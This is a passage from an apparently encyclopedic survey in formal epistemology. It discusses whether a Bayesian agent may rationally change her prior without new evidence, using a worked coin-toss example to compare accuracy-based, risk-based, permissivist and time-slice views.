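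This reasoning can support re-selection as well as oppose it. If an agent's prior were not immodest, she should replace it without waiting for new evidence, and keep replacing it until she reached one that was. Lewis found that this could happen with a measure of accuracy taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He proved that, under this measure, exactly one method in a family Carnap had studied was immodest on any given evidence, and that in some cases this method was absurd. For instance, after an agent had observed a single thing, it would make her certain that the next thing would be of the same kind. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and concluded that the measure of accuracy was probably at fault.

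Lewis returned to the problem in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), which reports a remedy from Stephen Spielman. If estimates of accuracy ignore circumstances that the evidence has ruled out, every method in Carnap's family is immodest on any evidence. That removes the absurd result, but it also means that immodesty can't help us choose among the methods.

Both priors for the coin pass the test under strictly proper measures, so the argument from accuracy does not show that anything is wrong with the even prior. It shows that an agent with the prior of 0.9 cannot approve of moving to 0.5 while she still judges by 0.9. If she moves anyway, by the same argument she should then stay at 0.5.

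### Why accuracy measures should be strictly proper

A defender of changeable priors may ask why accuracy measures should have this feature. Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, gives an argument derived from Graham Oddie. It has three premises: any probability function could be permissible on some evidence; an agent may adopt another credence function if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own; and she may not change her credences without receiving evidence. Together they imply that each probability function must have higher expected accuracy than any rival when the expectation is calculated with that function.

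The last premise assumes that priors should stay fixed, which is the point in dispute. Someone who accepts strict propriety because of that premise therefore cannot use strict propriety to argue for fixed priors. A related argument, from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, replaces the premise with the claim that a rational agent must regard her own credences as the best available. A defender of re-selection might question that claim too, if she believes that an agent can doubt her own standards.

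The defender of a fixed prior has better arguments. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew 2021) gives a version of Oddie's argument with a narrower premise. Suppose an agent's evidence consists only of the objective chances, and she has matched her credences to them. Nearly everyone agrees that she may not then move to different credences. Since any probability function might give the chances, this yields strict propriety. Those who think that priors may change in other cases can accept the premise, because here the evidence allows only one set of credences.

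Pettigrew also describes arguments that start from the idea of accuracy itself. On this approach, the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. Conditions are then placed on how to measure the distance between an agent's credences and the ideal ones, and it is proved that only strictly proper measures meet these conditions. These arguments depend on no assumption about when an agent may change her mind. The case for a fixed prior can therefore avoid circularity, but it has to rely on these conditions or on the premise about chances.

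### Planning how to respond to evidence

The agent can compare plans for responding to evidence, as well as fixed credences, by considering how accurate each plan would leave her in each possible case. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises expected accuracy when the accuracy measure is strictly proper and the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a set in which exactly one must be true.

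Suppose the agent will learn only whether the coin landed heads on all three tosses, and she scores only her credences about whether it is fair. Three possible plans compare as follows when she evaluates them using her prior of 0.9.

| Plan | Credence in "fair" after three heads | Credence in "fair" after at least one tail | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalise | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
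| Ignore the tosses | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Switch to the even prior after three heads, otherwise conditionalise | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

By her own standards, then, planning to re-select after three heads is worse than planning to ignore the coin.

The proof starts with the agent's conditional credences given three heads, which form a probability function. By strict propriety, that function has the best expected accuracy when she uses it to calculate the expectation, so no plan can do better in the three-heads case. The same reasoning covers the case of at least one tail. She then multiplies the expected accuracy in each case by her probability for that case and adds the results. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out an earlier argument by Brown that has the same structure but uses the utility of acts instead of the accuracy of credences.

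The theorem is about plans, and Gallow stresses that having a plan is different from being disposed to carry it out. A smoker may plan to refuse the next cigarette and still be disposed to accept it. The theorem therefore needs the same extra premise as Lewis's bets, that the agent must carry out any plan it was rational to make. Gallow thinks this premise is probably false and would be hard to justify to someone who cares only about accuracy.

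In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), Briggs and Pettigrew avoid judging plans by the agent's prior. They score the prior and the plan together by adding their accuracies. If the plan is not to conditionalise the prior, there is another prior and another plan that together are more accurate however things turn out. This is a stronger objection than low expected accuracy, since a plan with low expected accuracy may still turn out well. But the objection is to the combination of prior and plan. The agent who holds 0.9 and plans to move to 0.15 after three heads could make her position consistent by giving up either one, and the theorem does not settle which.

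### Learning as a change in what one values

Strict propriety also creates a difficulty for learning. Suppose the agent has just seen three heads but has not yet responded, so her credence is still 0.9. That credence gives an expected penalty of 0.35 for moving to 0.61 and 0.18 for staying at 0.9. If such a comparison were enough to show that she should not change her prior, it would also show that she should not conditionalise.

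In 2010, Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that the agent should add up expected accuracy only over the possibilities that her evidence leaves open. Under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, she then does best to conditionalise. Gallow asks what entitles an agent who cares only about accuracy to leave out the other possibilities. If she leaves them out because her evidence excludes them, she is relying on a rule about respecting evidence that she has not derived from accuracy.

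Leitgeb and Pettigrew also considered a rule on which the agent gives her evidence credence 1 and chooses, among the credence functions that do so, the one with the best expected accuracy over all possibilities. This raises the same question, and with the Brier score it also gives strange results. Gallow uses an example adapted from Ben Levinstein. Someone is 60 per cent confident that a prize is behind the left door and 40 per cent confident that it is behind the right. She is also 5 per cent confident that ghosts exist, which she regards as unrelated. When she learns that the prize is behind the right door, the rule preserves the differences between her remaining credences, whereas conditionalisation would preserve their ratios. Her credence in "right door and ghosts" rises from 2 to 32 per cent, and in "right door and no ghosts" from 38 to 68 per cent, so her overall credence in ghosts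 rises from 5 to 32 per cent.

Gallow's own proposal is that learning changes what it is rational for the agent to value. Once she has learned that there were three heads, she has reason to stop caring how accurate her credences would be if there had been a tail. In those possibilities, every credence function now has the same value for her, so they drop out of the comparison. Her probabilities have not changed yet, and she uses them to look for the x that minimises

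0.1125 × 2(1 − x)² + 0.0729 × 2x².

The solution is 0.1125/0.1854, or 0.61, which is what conditionalisation requires. On the usual view, the agent stops considering the excluded possibilities because she has become certain that they are not actual. On Gallow's view, she should become certain of this because she should no longer value accuracy in those possibilities.

Gallow argues that learning that some possibilities are not actual is reason enough to stop caring about them, even if the agent still thinks them likely. Gallow admits to having no general account of which experiences justify which changes in value, but points out that other Bayesians also owe an account of what evidence an experience provides. Park's *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes* (2025) extends the approach to uncertain evidence, the case that Jeffrey's rule covers.

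On Gallow's account, the agent may not change her credences without evidence, but this is only because nothing except learning changes her epistemic values. Suppose that, before any toss, the agent with the prior of 0.9 in "fair" came to care nine times as much about being accurate if the coin is biased as about being accurate if it is fair. Multiplying her credence of 0.1 in "biased" by nine makes it equal to her credence of 0.9 in "fair", so the best credence for her to adopt would be 0.5. The change in values would have led her to the even prior without any evidence.

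One reason to distrust a change of this sort resembles Lewis's point about stable trust. If the agent moves to 0.5 and keeps her new values, then by the same calculation she should move to 0.1, and then to about 0.01. Only certainty that the coin is biased would satisfy her. Gallow's change in values does not have this problem, because once the agent has given the excluded possibilities no credence, ceasing to value accuracy there has no further effect. To stop at 0.5, the agent who cares more about the biased case would have to return to her old values as soon as she had responded to the new ones, and it is hard to see what could justify both changes.

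### Ye's case for counting future accuracy

Ye accepts that accuracy is the goal, that the measure of accuracy should be strictly proper, and that a rational agent maximises expected accuracy. Ye still argues that changing priors can be rational, because an agent may care about how accurate she will be later as well as how accurate she is now.

Ye introduces the argument with a choice of lunch. A diner knows that the chicken salad has a value of 1 to her. She has never tried the duck-egg soup, which is equally likely to have a value of 5 or −5. If only today counts, she should order the salad, since the soup has an expected value of 0. But if she is coming back next week, she can try the soup today, then order it again if she likes it and the salad if she doesn't. Her expected total over the two visits is then 3, compared with 2 if she orders the salad both times.

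Ye then imagines an agent who is evenly divided between two possibilities. God promises to tell her which one is actual if she changes her prior to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye measures accuracy by the negative Brier score, so higher is better, and adds the agent's accuracy at the time of the change to her accuracy afterwards.

- If she keeps her prior, her score is −1/2 at each of the two times, and her total is −1.
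- If she changes it, her first score is −8/9 should the first possibility be actual and −2/9 should the second be. By her even credences, that averages −5/9. Her second score is 0, because she then knows the truth, so her expected total is −5/9.

She therefore gives up 1/18 in expected accuracy now and gains 1/2 later. If she would learn nothing without the change, and would retain the new prior if God broke his promise, the change would still be worthwhile as long as she thought the chance of his keeping it was better than one in five.

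The agent with the coin would find such a trade much less attractive. Moving from 0.9 to 0.5 would immediately raise her expected inaccuracy by 0.32, and knowing the truth at a single later time could lower it by only 0.18. The change would improve her expected accuracy overall only if she counted her accuracy at two or more later times.

Another problem with the example of God's promise is that someone who learns the whole truth ends up with the same credences whatever her prior was. Most evidence is weaker, so her credences still depend on her prior. Suppose that in return for adopting the even prior, the agent learns only whether all three tosses landed heads. By her original standards, her later credences have an expected penalty of 0.29 if she updates the even prior, compared with 0.18 if she had kept the prior of 0.9 and learned nothing. She benefits only if she goes back to 0.9 before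 updating, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.14. In such a case, Ye's argument supports adopting a prior temporarily to get information, but not reasoning from it afterwards.

Outside such stories, the argument from accuracy depends on whether changing a prior brings information. Ye gives two reasons to think it sometimes does. First, according to research on motivated reasoning that Ye cites, people are better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so an agent who has changed her prior may find it easier to see what was wrong with the old one. Second, confidence in a theory can motivate a scientist to run experiments she would not have bothered with while neutral, and Ye holds that pretending to be confident will not always have the same effect.

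These claims about people are plausible, but each effect has a possible drawback. An agent who becomes better at criticising her old prior presumably becomes worse at criticising her new one. Confidence may lead one scientist to run an experiment and another to think it unnecessary. An agent who cares about accuracy and can toss the coin doesn't need to change her prior first, since by her present standards looking at the tosses already reduces her expected penalty from 0.18 to 0.14. The argument works only for an agent who would not otherwise look for the evidence. Ye acknowledges that it may apply only to agents who are less than ideally rational, and describes it as a contribution to "second-best epistemology". Ye also excludes cases in which the agent has little time left, already has most of the relevant evidence, or will receive the same evidence whatever she believes. The tosses in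 the original example are a case of the last kind.

Evidentialists, who think credences should fit one's evidence, will object that the agent in the story adopts an unsupported credence because someone has offered her a reward for it. For them, it makes little difference that the reward is knowledge. Ye replies that the argument addresses only those who judge a change of prior by its expected accuracy, and adds that the policy is compatible with a "dynamic" evidentialism, on which violations should become rarer as an inquiry goes on. As the agent gathers evidence, she has less left to discover and so less to gain from changing her prior.

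This second reply will probably not satisfy the objector, who thinks even a single violation is unacceptable. The decline is also only a tendency. If someone offered the agent a valuable piece of information late in her inquiry, by Ye's reasoning she should change her prior then too. The underlying dispute is about whether the benefits of having a credence can be reasons for having it, and the calculations of expected accuracy do not settle that.

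### Choosing a prior by one's attitude to risk

An agent cannot use expected accuracy to choose her first prior, because she needs a prior to calculate it. Pettigrew argues that she should use her attitude to risk instead. For each candidate prior, she ranks the possible outcomes from most to least accurate and assigns a weight to each position in the ranking. She then chooses a prior with the highest weighted total accuracy. A bold agent gives more weight to the best cases, and a cautious one to the worst. Pettigrew thinks that many attitudes to risk are permissible, which leads him to permissivism about credences.

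When the only possibilities are "fair" and "biased", an agent who puts a weight of 0.9 on the best case and 0.1 on the worst will choose a credence of 0.9 in one of them, and the rule allows either. An agent who gives the worst case at least half the weight will choose the even prior, whose penalty is 0.50 whichever possibility is true. The two priors in the coin example could therefore belong to a bold agent and a cautious one.

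Once the agent has a prior, Pettigrew wants her to maximise expected accuracy, and he adopts Gallow's argument to show that she should conditionalise. If the bold agent instead used the risk rule to choose her new credences directly after three heads, she could choose 0.9 again. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it doesn't reflect how much more likely three heads are if the coin is biased.

The results can differ even when the evidence only excludes a possibility. Suppose there are three possibilities, and the agent's weights, from best case to worst, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She may choose a prior that assigns those same values to the possibilities in order. She then learns that the third is not actual. Conditionalising gives her credences of 0.625 and 0.375 in the other two. If she instead applies the risk rule directly, using the Brier score and considering only credences that respect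 the evidence, she gets 0.6 and 0.4. The same weights also allowed her to begin with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, in which case conditionalising would give about 0.71 and 0.29. The direct method would still allow 0.6 and 0.4, because it does not depend on her prior.

In the blog post *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, Pettigrew considers several repairs. One applies the risk rule to a prior and an updating plan together. This does lead to conditionalisation, but the permissible priors then depend on what else the agent might have learned, which she may not know at the start. Pettigrew also doubts in the post that an agent who chose her prior by a risk-sensitive rule can go on to use expected accuracy, which is neutral about risk. He later answers that her prior already reflects her attitude to risk, so using a risk-sensitive rule again would count that attitude twice.

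An agent's attitude to risk may change. Suppose the bold agent has chosen a prior of 0.9, updated to 0.61 after seeing three heads, and then become cautious. If she were starting again, she would choose the even prior, and updating it on the same tosses would take her to 0.15. But on Pettigrew's two-stage account, the risk rule is for an agent who has no probabilities yet. She already has probabilities, and according to them, switching to 0.15 would raise her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.90. Her new caution therefore seems to give her no reason to re-select her prior.

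She may find this hard to accept, because her only reason for choosing 0.9 over 0.5 was an attitude she has since given up, and if she keeps the prior, that attitude will keep shaping everything she believes about the coin. The worry about double counting does not apply to her, since starting again would count only her new attitude, and only once. Whether she may start again depends on whether a prior still needs the support of the attitude that selected it. Comparisons of expected accuracy cannot settle this, because they assume the prior she is thinking of giving up.

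## Switching priors when the evidence has not changed

Suppose the agent has seen three heads and will see no further tosses. On Monday she holds the prior of 0.9, and her credence that the coin is fair is 0.61. On Tuesday she adopts the even prior, and her credence is 0.15. On Wednesday she returns to the prior of 0.9 and a credence of 0.61. She has made no errors of arithmetic, and each day her credence fits all three tosses by the standards she holds that day. Most people would think that something is wrong with her, but a short argument implies that nothing is:

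1. Her evidence permits either prior.
2. What she ought to believe on any day depends only on her state of mind that day.
3. So she may hold either credence on any day, whatever she believed the day before.

The arguments from betting losses and accuracy do not settle whether she may switch priors. The first applies only to switches that she plans or can predict, and the second depends on evaluating each switch by the credences she held before it. If premise 2 is true, what she thought on Monday no longer constrains what she may think on Tuesday.

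An objection that rules out her switching priors every day may or may not also rule out a single, considered change of prior, so it matters which premise is false and why.

### Whether the evidence permits both priors

The case for permissivism usually begins with ordinary disagreement. Gideon Rosen cited divided juries and palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and thought it obvious that nobody in such a dispute has to be unreasonable. Hedden, who favours uniqueness, replies that jurors who heard the same testimony still bring different memories and background knowledge to it, so their total evidence differs. A juror can also be as sensible as other people and still fall short of ideal rationality.

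The best-known argument for uniqueness comes from Roger White. In Podgorski's reconstruction in *Dynamic Permissivism*, a belief is rational only if the agent's total evidence supports it, and the same evidence cannot support both a claim and its negation. Hedden makes the corresponding point about credences, that the same evidence cannot support one proposition to two different degrees.

A permissivist can answer that evidence supports a credence only relative to a starting point. Podgorski finds versions of this answer in Meacham, for whom the starting point is a prior, and in Miriam Schoenfield, for whom it is the agent's epistemic standards. A bolder permissivist would say that an agent with fixed standards can still choose between two credences. Few permissivists go that far, except perhaps about credences as close together as 39 and 40 per cent.

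If support is relative to standards, the agent's standards allow her only one credence at any moment. This rules out changing her credence while keeping the same standards, but the agent in the puzzle changes both at once, so each day she has the credence her current standards allow. To rule out her switching, the permissivist needs a rule about changing standards, and such a rule would have to relate her standards on one day to her standards on another.

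Permissivists also have to explain why an agent should trust a prior that she could rationally have lacked. Suppose she learns that, when she was a child, a scientist tossed a coin to decide whether she would grow up with the prior of 0.9 or the even one. Podgorski describes a similar case and thinks the discovery would plausibly justify her in losing confidence in her conclusions. They look good by her own standards, but this is little reassurance because the toss gave her those standards. This worry weakens her reasons for keeping her prior without giving her any reason to adopt the other one, which is just as arbitrary.

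Hedden avoids these difficulties by combining ur-prior conditionalisation with the claim that everyone should use the same prior, P, because it is the only rational one. If P gives 0.9 to "fair", the agent should have credence 0.61 on all three days, and on Tuesday she is mistaken. If she follows P, her beliefs will be stable as long as her evidence is, without any rule that links one day to the next. Hedden applies the same reasoning to Fickle Frank, an imaginary physicist who changes his mind three times in one day about which interpretation of quantum mechanics to favour, all on the same evidence. On this view, Frank is at fault because most of his opinions that day do not fit his evidence. A colleague who held one of those ill-fitting opinions throughout his career would be just as mistaken as Frank was while Frank held it.

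Uniqueness therefore gives an agent no reason to keep a prior just because she already holds it. If her prior is wrong, she should replace it at once, regardless of her history.

It is hard to say which function P is. Carnap failed to find formal principles to identify it, and attempts to give every possibility equal probability have led to contradictions, because the possibilities can be divided up in different ways. Hedden relies instead on substantive requirements, such as favouring simpler and more explanatory hypotheses. These can conflict, and he doubts that there is one correct way to weigh them. If there isn't, he suggests that a rational agent should hold the whole set of priors that the acceptable weightings produce. If 0.9 and 0.5 were the only acceptable priors for the coin, she would hold both resulting posteriors, 0.61 and 0.15, every day instead of switching between them.

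This proposal stops the switching, but it makes anyone who holds only the prior of 0.9, or only the even prior, irrational, although both were supposed to be acceptable starting points. The agent must also still judge which weightings are acceptable. If she changes her mind about that, she will change the set, and the same questions arise about the set as about a single prior.

Hedden notes that a permissivist could also accept the puzzle's conclusion and deny that switching is irrational. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must give up the criticism of Frank.

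### Time-slice rationality

Premise 2, which Hedden names Synchronicity, is one half of the view he calls time-slice rationality. Under Synchronicity, what someone ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on her attitudes at other times, though her past may still matter indirectly, for example by leaving her with memories. The other half, Impartiality, is that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

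Sarah Moss holds a similar view, called "time-slice epistemology". *Don't Stop Believing* (Carr 2015) quotes a passage in which Moss calls it naive to understand conditionalisation as a rule that literally connects an agent's credences at two times. She would read it as a constraint on credences at a single time.

Hedden's main argument concerns personal identity. Imagine a machine that scans a traveller in New York, vaporises her, and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveller. Suppose the Los Angeles copy learns something new. Hedden thinks we can tell what she should believe from her evidence alone, without settling that dispute. But conditionalisation, as usually stated, requires her to start from the traveller's credences only if she is the traveller. Replacing identity with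 psychological continuity does not satisfy him, because continuity comes in degrees and he sees no reason why it should affect what someone's evidence supports.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends norms for belief over time without relying on personal identity. He argues that whenever one belief state develops out of another, we can ask how it should develop. For this purpose, the copies count as continuing the traveller's beliefs, whether or not they are the same person as the traveller. He concedes that it is hard to say exactly which processes count as one belief state developing out of another, but this is a much smaller problem than having to settle personal identity first.

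The other argument for premise 2 is a mild form of internalism. According to Hedden, being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. Past credences are then as external to an agent as facts about the outside world. Schwarz replies that minds extend over time, so a norm on how a mind changes does not depend on anything outside it. The norm applies to the process that starts from the old state, and does not assume that the agent can look up her old credences and decide what to do with them.

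Internalism is most persuasive when an agent has lost all access to her past. But on Tuesday, the agent in the puzzle remembers what she believed on Monday and why, so Monday's credence is part of her present perspective, and an internalist could allow it to matter.

Carr argues that premise 2 may leave no norms of coherence. Many philosophers think that a person's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of her behavioural dispositions. On that view, the facts that give her credence 0.6 in a proposition also give her credence 0.4 in its negation, so she cannot be incoherent within any one context. She can be incoherent only across times or contexts. This argument depends on a disputed theory of belief, but it shows that the requirement to be coherent at a given moment is a less secure foundation than it seems.

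### Rules that use only the present

A permissivist who accepts premise 2 might try to prevent switching with a rule about the agent's present state. Hedden mentions a rule against being disposed, at any time, to abandon one's current credences for others. An agent who intends on Monday to switch on Tuesday would break this rule, but an agent who switched without any prior disposition to do so would not. Hedden observes that people do not always act as they are disposed to, so an agent could obey the rule and still fluctuate a great deal.

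Meacham has proposed a rule that uses the agent's present beliefs about her earlier credences, though without committing himself to the time-slice view. Cassell (2025), in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, sets it out. The agent considers each credence function she might have had before her latest evidence, and averages their recommendations:

new credence in H = sum, over possible earlier functions, of (credence that the function was hers) × (its probability for H given the new evidence).

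Suppose she sees a fourth head but cannot remember whether her credence in "fair" was 0.61 or 0.15. Updating from those figures would give 0.46 and 0.09, so if she thinks the two earlier credences are equally likely to have been hers, she should move to about 0.27. If she has no new evidence and remembers having credence 0.61, the rule requires her to keep that credence. The rule therefore stops the daily switching without assuming uniqueness, as long as she has a good memory. But it gives her own earlier credences a role that other people's do not have, so Hedden could not adopt it without giving up Impartiality.

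Cassell also objects that people often have no opinion about their earlier credences, in which case Meacham's rule gives no answer. An agent can also be certain but wrong about an earlier credence, and ordinary conditionalisation would then have her start from the credence she really had. Cassell concludes that the rule is not close enough to conditionalisation to be a good substitute.

Cassell thinks Hedden's rule fails when an agent's evidence conflicts. Suppose the third toss looked like heads, and the agent remembers this, but a photograph now seems to show tails. If the agent's total evidence includes both that the toss landed heads and that it landed tails, the agent has to conditionalise on a contradiction, which has probability zero. One could avoid this by counting only true propositions as evidence. Cassell objects that the rule would then depend on a substantial theory of evidence,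 whereas Hedden wants it to work with any theory of evidence.

Cassell proposes a substitute of her own, in which the agent weighs conflicting evidence by how reliable she now thinks its sources were. Suppose the agent has credence 0.75 that her eyes were the more reliable source and 0.25 that the photograph is. With a prior of 0.9, her credence in "fair" would be 0.61 if the third toss landed heads and 0.93 if it landed tails, so she should settle at about 0.69. The proposal deals with the conflict but retains a uniquely rational prior, so it prevents switching for the same reason that Hedden's rule does and doesn't help a permissivist.

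### The forgotten coin toss

If only the agent's present state matters, evidence that has left no trace in her mind cannot affect what she should believe. Carr regards this as perhaps the most serious problem for the time-slice view. In her example, a man with strong opinions about capital punishment learns of a study that counts against them. He involuntarily discards the study, and it has no lasting effect on him. A time-slice theorist cannot fault his present beliefs, because they fit the evidence he has left, even though discarding unwelcome evidence is a standard example of irrationality.

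The opposite verdict is attractive in cases of ordinary forgetting. Suppose the agent with the prior of 0.9 forgets the three heads. She has learned nothing new, so conditionalisation requires her to stay at 0.61. If P also gives 0.9 to "fair", Hedden's rule returns her to 0.9, because her evidence no longer includes the tosses.

The case is less clear than it looks because, as Schwarz points out, a belief an agent still holds may itself be evidence about what she once knew. If she remembers that she began at 0.9 and saw three tosses, and now finds herself at 0.61, she can work out that all three landed heads, because even one tail would have left her above 0.9.

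The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case that removes such clues, and Hedden uses it against conditionalisation. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will get there. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and as she arrives the guardians replace her memories with false memories of a journey through the mountains. She knows these rules in advance. The coin lands heads, so she sees the mountains on her way and becomes certain that it landed heads.

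Once she arrives, she would have the same apparent memories whichever way the coin had landed. Her probability for heads, given those memories, is therefore

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Hedden concludes that the traveller's credence about her route should drop from 1 to 0.5. But conditionalisation requires her to remain certain, because she learned nothing on arrival that bears on her route.

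Neither verdict involves a new prior. The traveller began with credence 0.5 in heads, moved to 1 because of what she saw, and on Hedden's view returns to 0.5 because she no longer has that evidence. Ur-prior conditionalisation gives 0.5 if her total evidence is what she has now, and 1 if it is everything she has ever received. A fall in her credence without new evidence therefore does not show that she has changed her standards.

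Carr accepts that people cannot help forgetting, but denies that this makes forgetting ideal. Nobody can believe every logical consequence of her beliefs either, yet many philosophers still treat doing so as an ideal. Carr compares norms of rationality to traffic laws. A driver should avoid getting a speeding ticket, but if she gets one she should pay it. Similarly, an agent should be coherent over time, but if she cannot, she should at least be coherent now. On this approach, the man who discarded the study has fallen short of the ideal, even if his remaining beliefs are coherent.

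Losing evidence can also be worthwhile if the agent gains enough in return. Carr develops an example from Christensen. A coin is either fair or biased to land heads three times in four, and an agent and her colleague each start with credence 1/2 in each possibility. The agent learns that one toss landed heads, while the colleague learns whether the coin is fair. A device can replace the agent's credences with her colleague's, but she will no longer know how the toss landed. Her expected Brier penalty, calculated over the four combinations of coin and result, is 0.48 if she refuses and about 0.28 if she accepts.

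The exchange violates conditionalisation because she gives up a certainty. But she and her colleague had the same prior, and the credences she receives are that prior updated on what the colleague learned. So she has exchanged her evidence for her colleague's without changing her standards. Carr leaves open whether defenders of norms on how credences change over time should reject such exchanges or adopt a more liberal rule than conditionalisation.

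### When the evidence deteriorates

Schwarz argues that an agent should sometimes keep a belief that her earlier evidence supported even though her present evidence does not. He does not reach this conclusion in a case similar to the traveller's, although his argument might seem to imply that the traveller should remain certain of heads.

In that example, exactly one of three chests contains a treasure. An experimenter opens the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If the agent sees the treasure, he puts her overnight into the state she would have been in if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday she therefore seems to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure was. Schwarz thinks she should have credence 1/3 in each location, as if she had learned nothing, because she knew that her beliefs on Wednesday would not reflect what she had seen. The same reasoning appears to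 give the traveller a credence of 0.5. The two sides can therefore agree about the credence in Shangri-La but disagree about the reason for it.

The chest example is also a problem for the proposal to avoid the difficulty by counting only genuine memories as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both of the agent's memories are genuine, and she should be confident of blue. If it is in the red or the green chest, one memory is false, and her evidence leaves two locations open, one of them blue. Her credence in blue should therefore rise from 1/3 to at least 1/2 wherever the treasure is, and she could have predicted this on Monday.

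The real disagreement arises when nobody interferes with the agent's memory. Schwarz imagines a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads, and a machine that can turn one person into many copies. The agent and her friend Pedro fall asleep. If the coin lands heads, the machine turns Pedro into 99 copies, and if it lands tails, it turns the agent into 99 copies. The resulting hundred people wake in a hundred identical rooms. The agent can tell that she is not Pedro or one of his copies. If she could equally well be in any of the rooms, the probability of this is 0.01 given heads and 0.99 given tails, so her evidence supports a credence in heads of

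(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

She has lost no evidence, and she expected everything she has found. Schwarz therefore thinks she should keep her credence of 0.99. His principle is, roughly, that she should not revise a belief in response to information she rationally regarded as irrelevant to it before receiving it.

Without such a principle, an agent could manipulate her own beliefs. Suppose someone finds a lump in her neck and fears cancer. She could have a hundred copies of herself made, each with a harmless cyst. If she follows her present evidence, she will then be confident that she is one of the copies and has nothing to fear, even though she has learned nothing about the original lump.

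These cases depend on the assumption that an agent should divide her credence equally among the places where she might be, given her evidence. Someone who rejects this assumption need not accept 0.5 for the coin. Schwarz answers that unequal weights would need a justification, and that changing the weights will not remove every such conflict. He admits that his examples are far-fetched and may have little practical importance, but they seriously challenge premise 2, because in them the agent loses confidence that she could have kept by not changing her opinion.

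Schwarz's principle also counts against the agent in the puzzle, who revises her credence on Tuesday without receiving any information. However, he allows that the principle may need exceptions, including one for agents who change their epistemic perspective. A considered change of prior could be such a change, so someone can accept his defence of norms over time without accepting that priors must stay fixed.

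### Reasoning that takes time

Carr describes a more extreme version of the daily switcher, an agent whose beliefs change at random every minute into a new set that is perfectly coherent and fits her current experience. She would say that she comes from Orlando, a minute later Paris, and a minute after that Guelph. A time-slice theorist has to count her as ideally rational. Carr thinks she is plainly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable. A time-slice theorist may reply that if her memories change along with her beliefs, her evidence changes too, but for Carr her evidence includes what she received in the past.

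Titelbaum (2015) argues in *Continuing On* that changing beliefs without new evidence undermines reasoning, which must take time. In the coin example, suppose the agent is working out her credence that the coin is fair after three heads. Using her prior of 0.9, she calculates that the probability of a fair coin and three heads is 0.1125. She then switches to the even prior and gets 0.3645 for the probability of a biased coin and three heads. Dividing 0.1125 by the sum gives about 0.24, which is not the right answer on either prior.

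In *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), a chapter of his book on time-slice rationality, Hedden replies that reasoning is a self-help tool for agents with limited powers, so a theory of ideal rationality need not include norms for it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) disputes this and proposes at least one such norm, that an agent should fill in the details of her partial plans.

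Hedden may be right about an agent who could work everything out instantly, since she would have no reasoning to interrupt. For anyone else, the interruption is a real drawback of switching priors, and it grows as the switches become more frequent. The objection is much weaker against someone who finishes her calculation, changes her prior once, and then repeats the whole calculation from the new prior.

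Podgorski also applies norms to processes, though his main subject is full belief. He proposes that when a rational agent forms or reaffirms a belief by considering a question, the evidence she takes into account must support the belief. He rejects the principle that her evidence must support her beliefs at every moment. Further norms determine when she must consider a question and how much of her evidence she must consult. These can depend on practical matters. For example, someone who hears relevant news on the radio need not stop to think about it if his flat is on fire.

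How quickly evidence arrives can also matter. Someone who receives a large amount of contrary evidence at once has to reconsider, but someone who receives the same evidence in tiny monthly instalments over twenty years may never have to, because no single instalment seems likely to make a difference. The two can end up with the same evidence and opposite beliefs without either being irrational.

Podgorski can combine this permissive view with the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of attitudes. The agent then has some freedom over when and how hard to think, but none over what to conclude from the evidence she considers. If she went over the same three tosses on Monday and Tuesday, she could not properly reach different conclusions. But she could change her mind without new evidence if on Tuesday she took account of something she already knew but had overlooked. She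 would then be using her evidence better, and her prior could stay the same.

Podgorski also allows that someone could combine his view with the claim that several sets of standards are permissible. His norms would then leave open whether an agent may exchange one set for another. Carr explores a principle that would settle this. Under diachronic evidentialism, as she calls it, an agent should change her epistemic state only by updating on new evidence. This would forbid every re-selection, but her examples do not require so strong a principle. The agent from Orlando, Paris and Guelph changes her beliefs at random, and the man with the discarded study protects his from criticism. Levi's demand that an agent change her standards only for a good reason would also rule out random changes, but it would allow her to re-select a prior if she had such a reason.

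## Good reasons for revising one's standards

Rudolf Carnap thought that an agent dissatisfied with her method of reasoning from evidence could look for another. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he described such a method as an instrument for forming expectations, and wrote that its user may change it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* quotes the passage. A discussion note, *Carnap on Defining “Degree of Confirmation”* (1956), lists performance, economy and aesthetic satisfaction among his grounds for changing methods.

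Carnap's methods differ in a parameter, λ (lambda), which controls how quickly an agent's expectations move towards the frequencies she observes. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, explains it with an urn that holds balls of three colours. Six draws have produced four blue balls, one green and one red. The probability that the next ball will be blue is then

(4 + λ/3) / (6 + λ).

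The agent reasons as if she had already seen λ extra draws, divided equally among the colours. If λ is small, the real draws soon outweigh the imaginary ones.

| λ | Probability of blue after 4 blue in 6 draws | Probability of blue after 40 blue in 60 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
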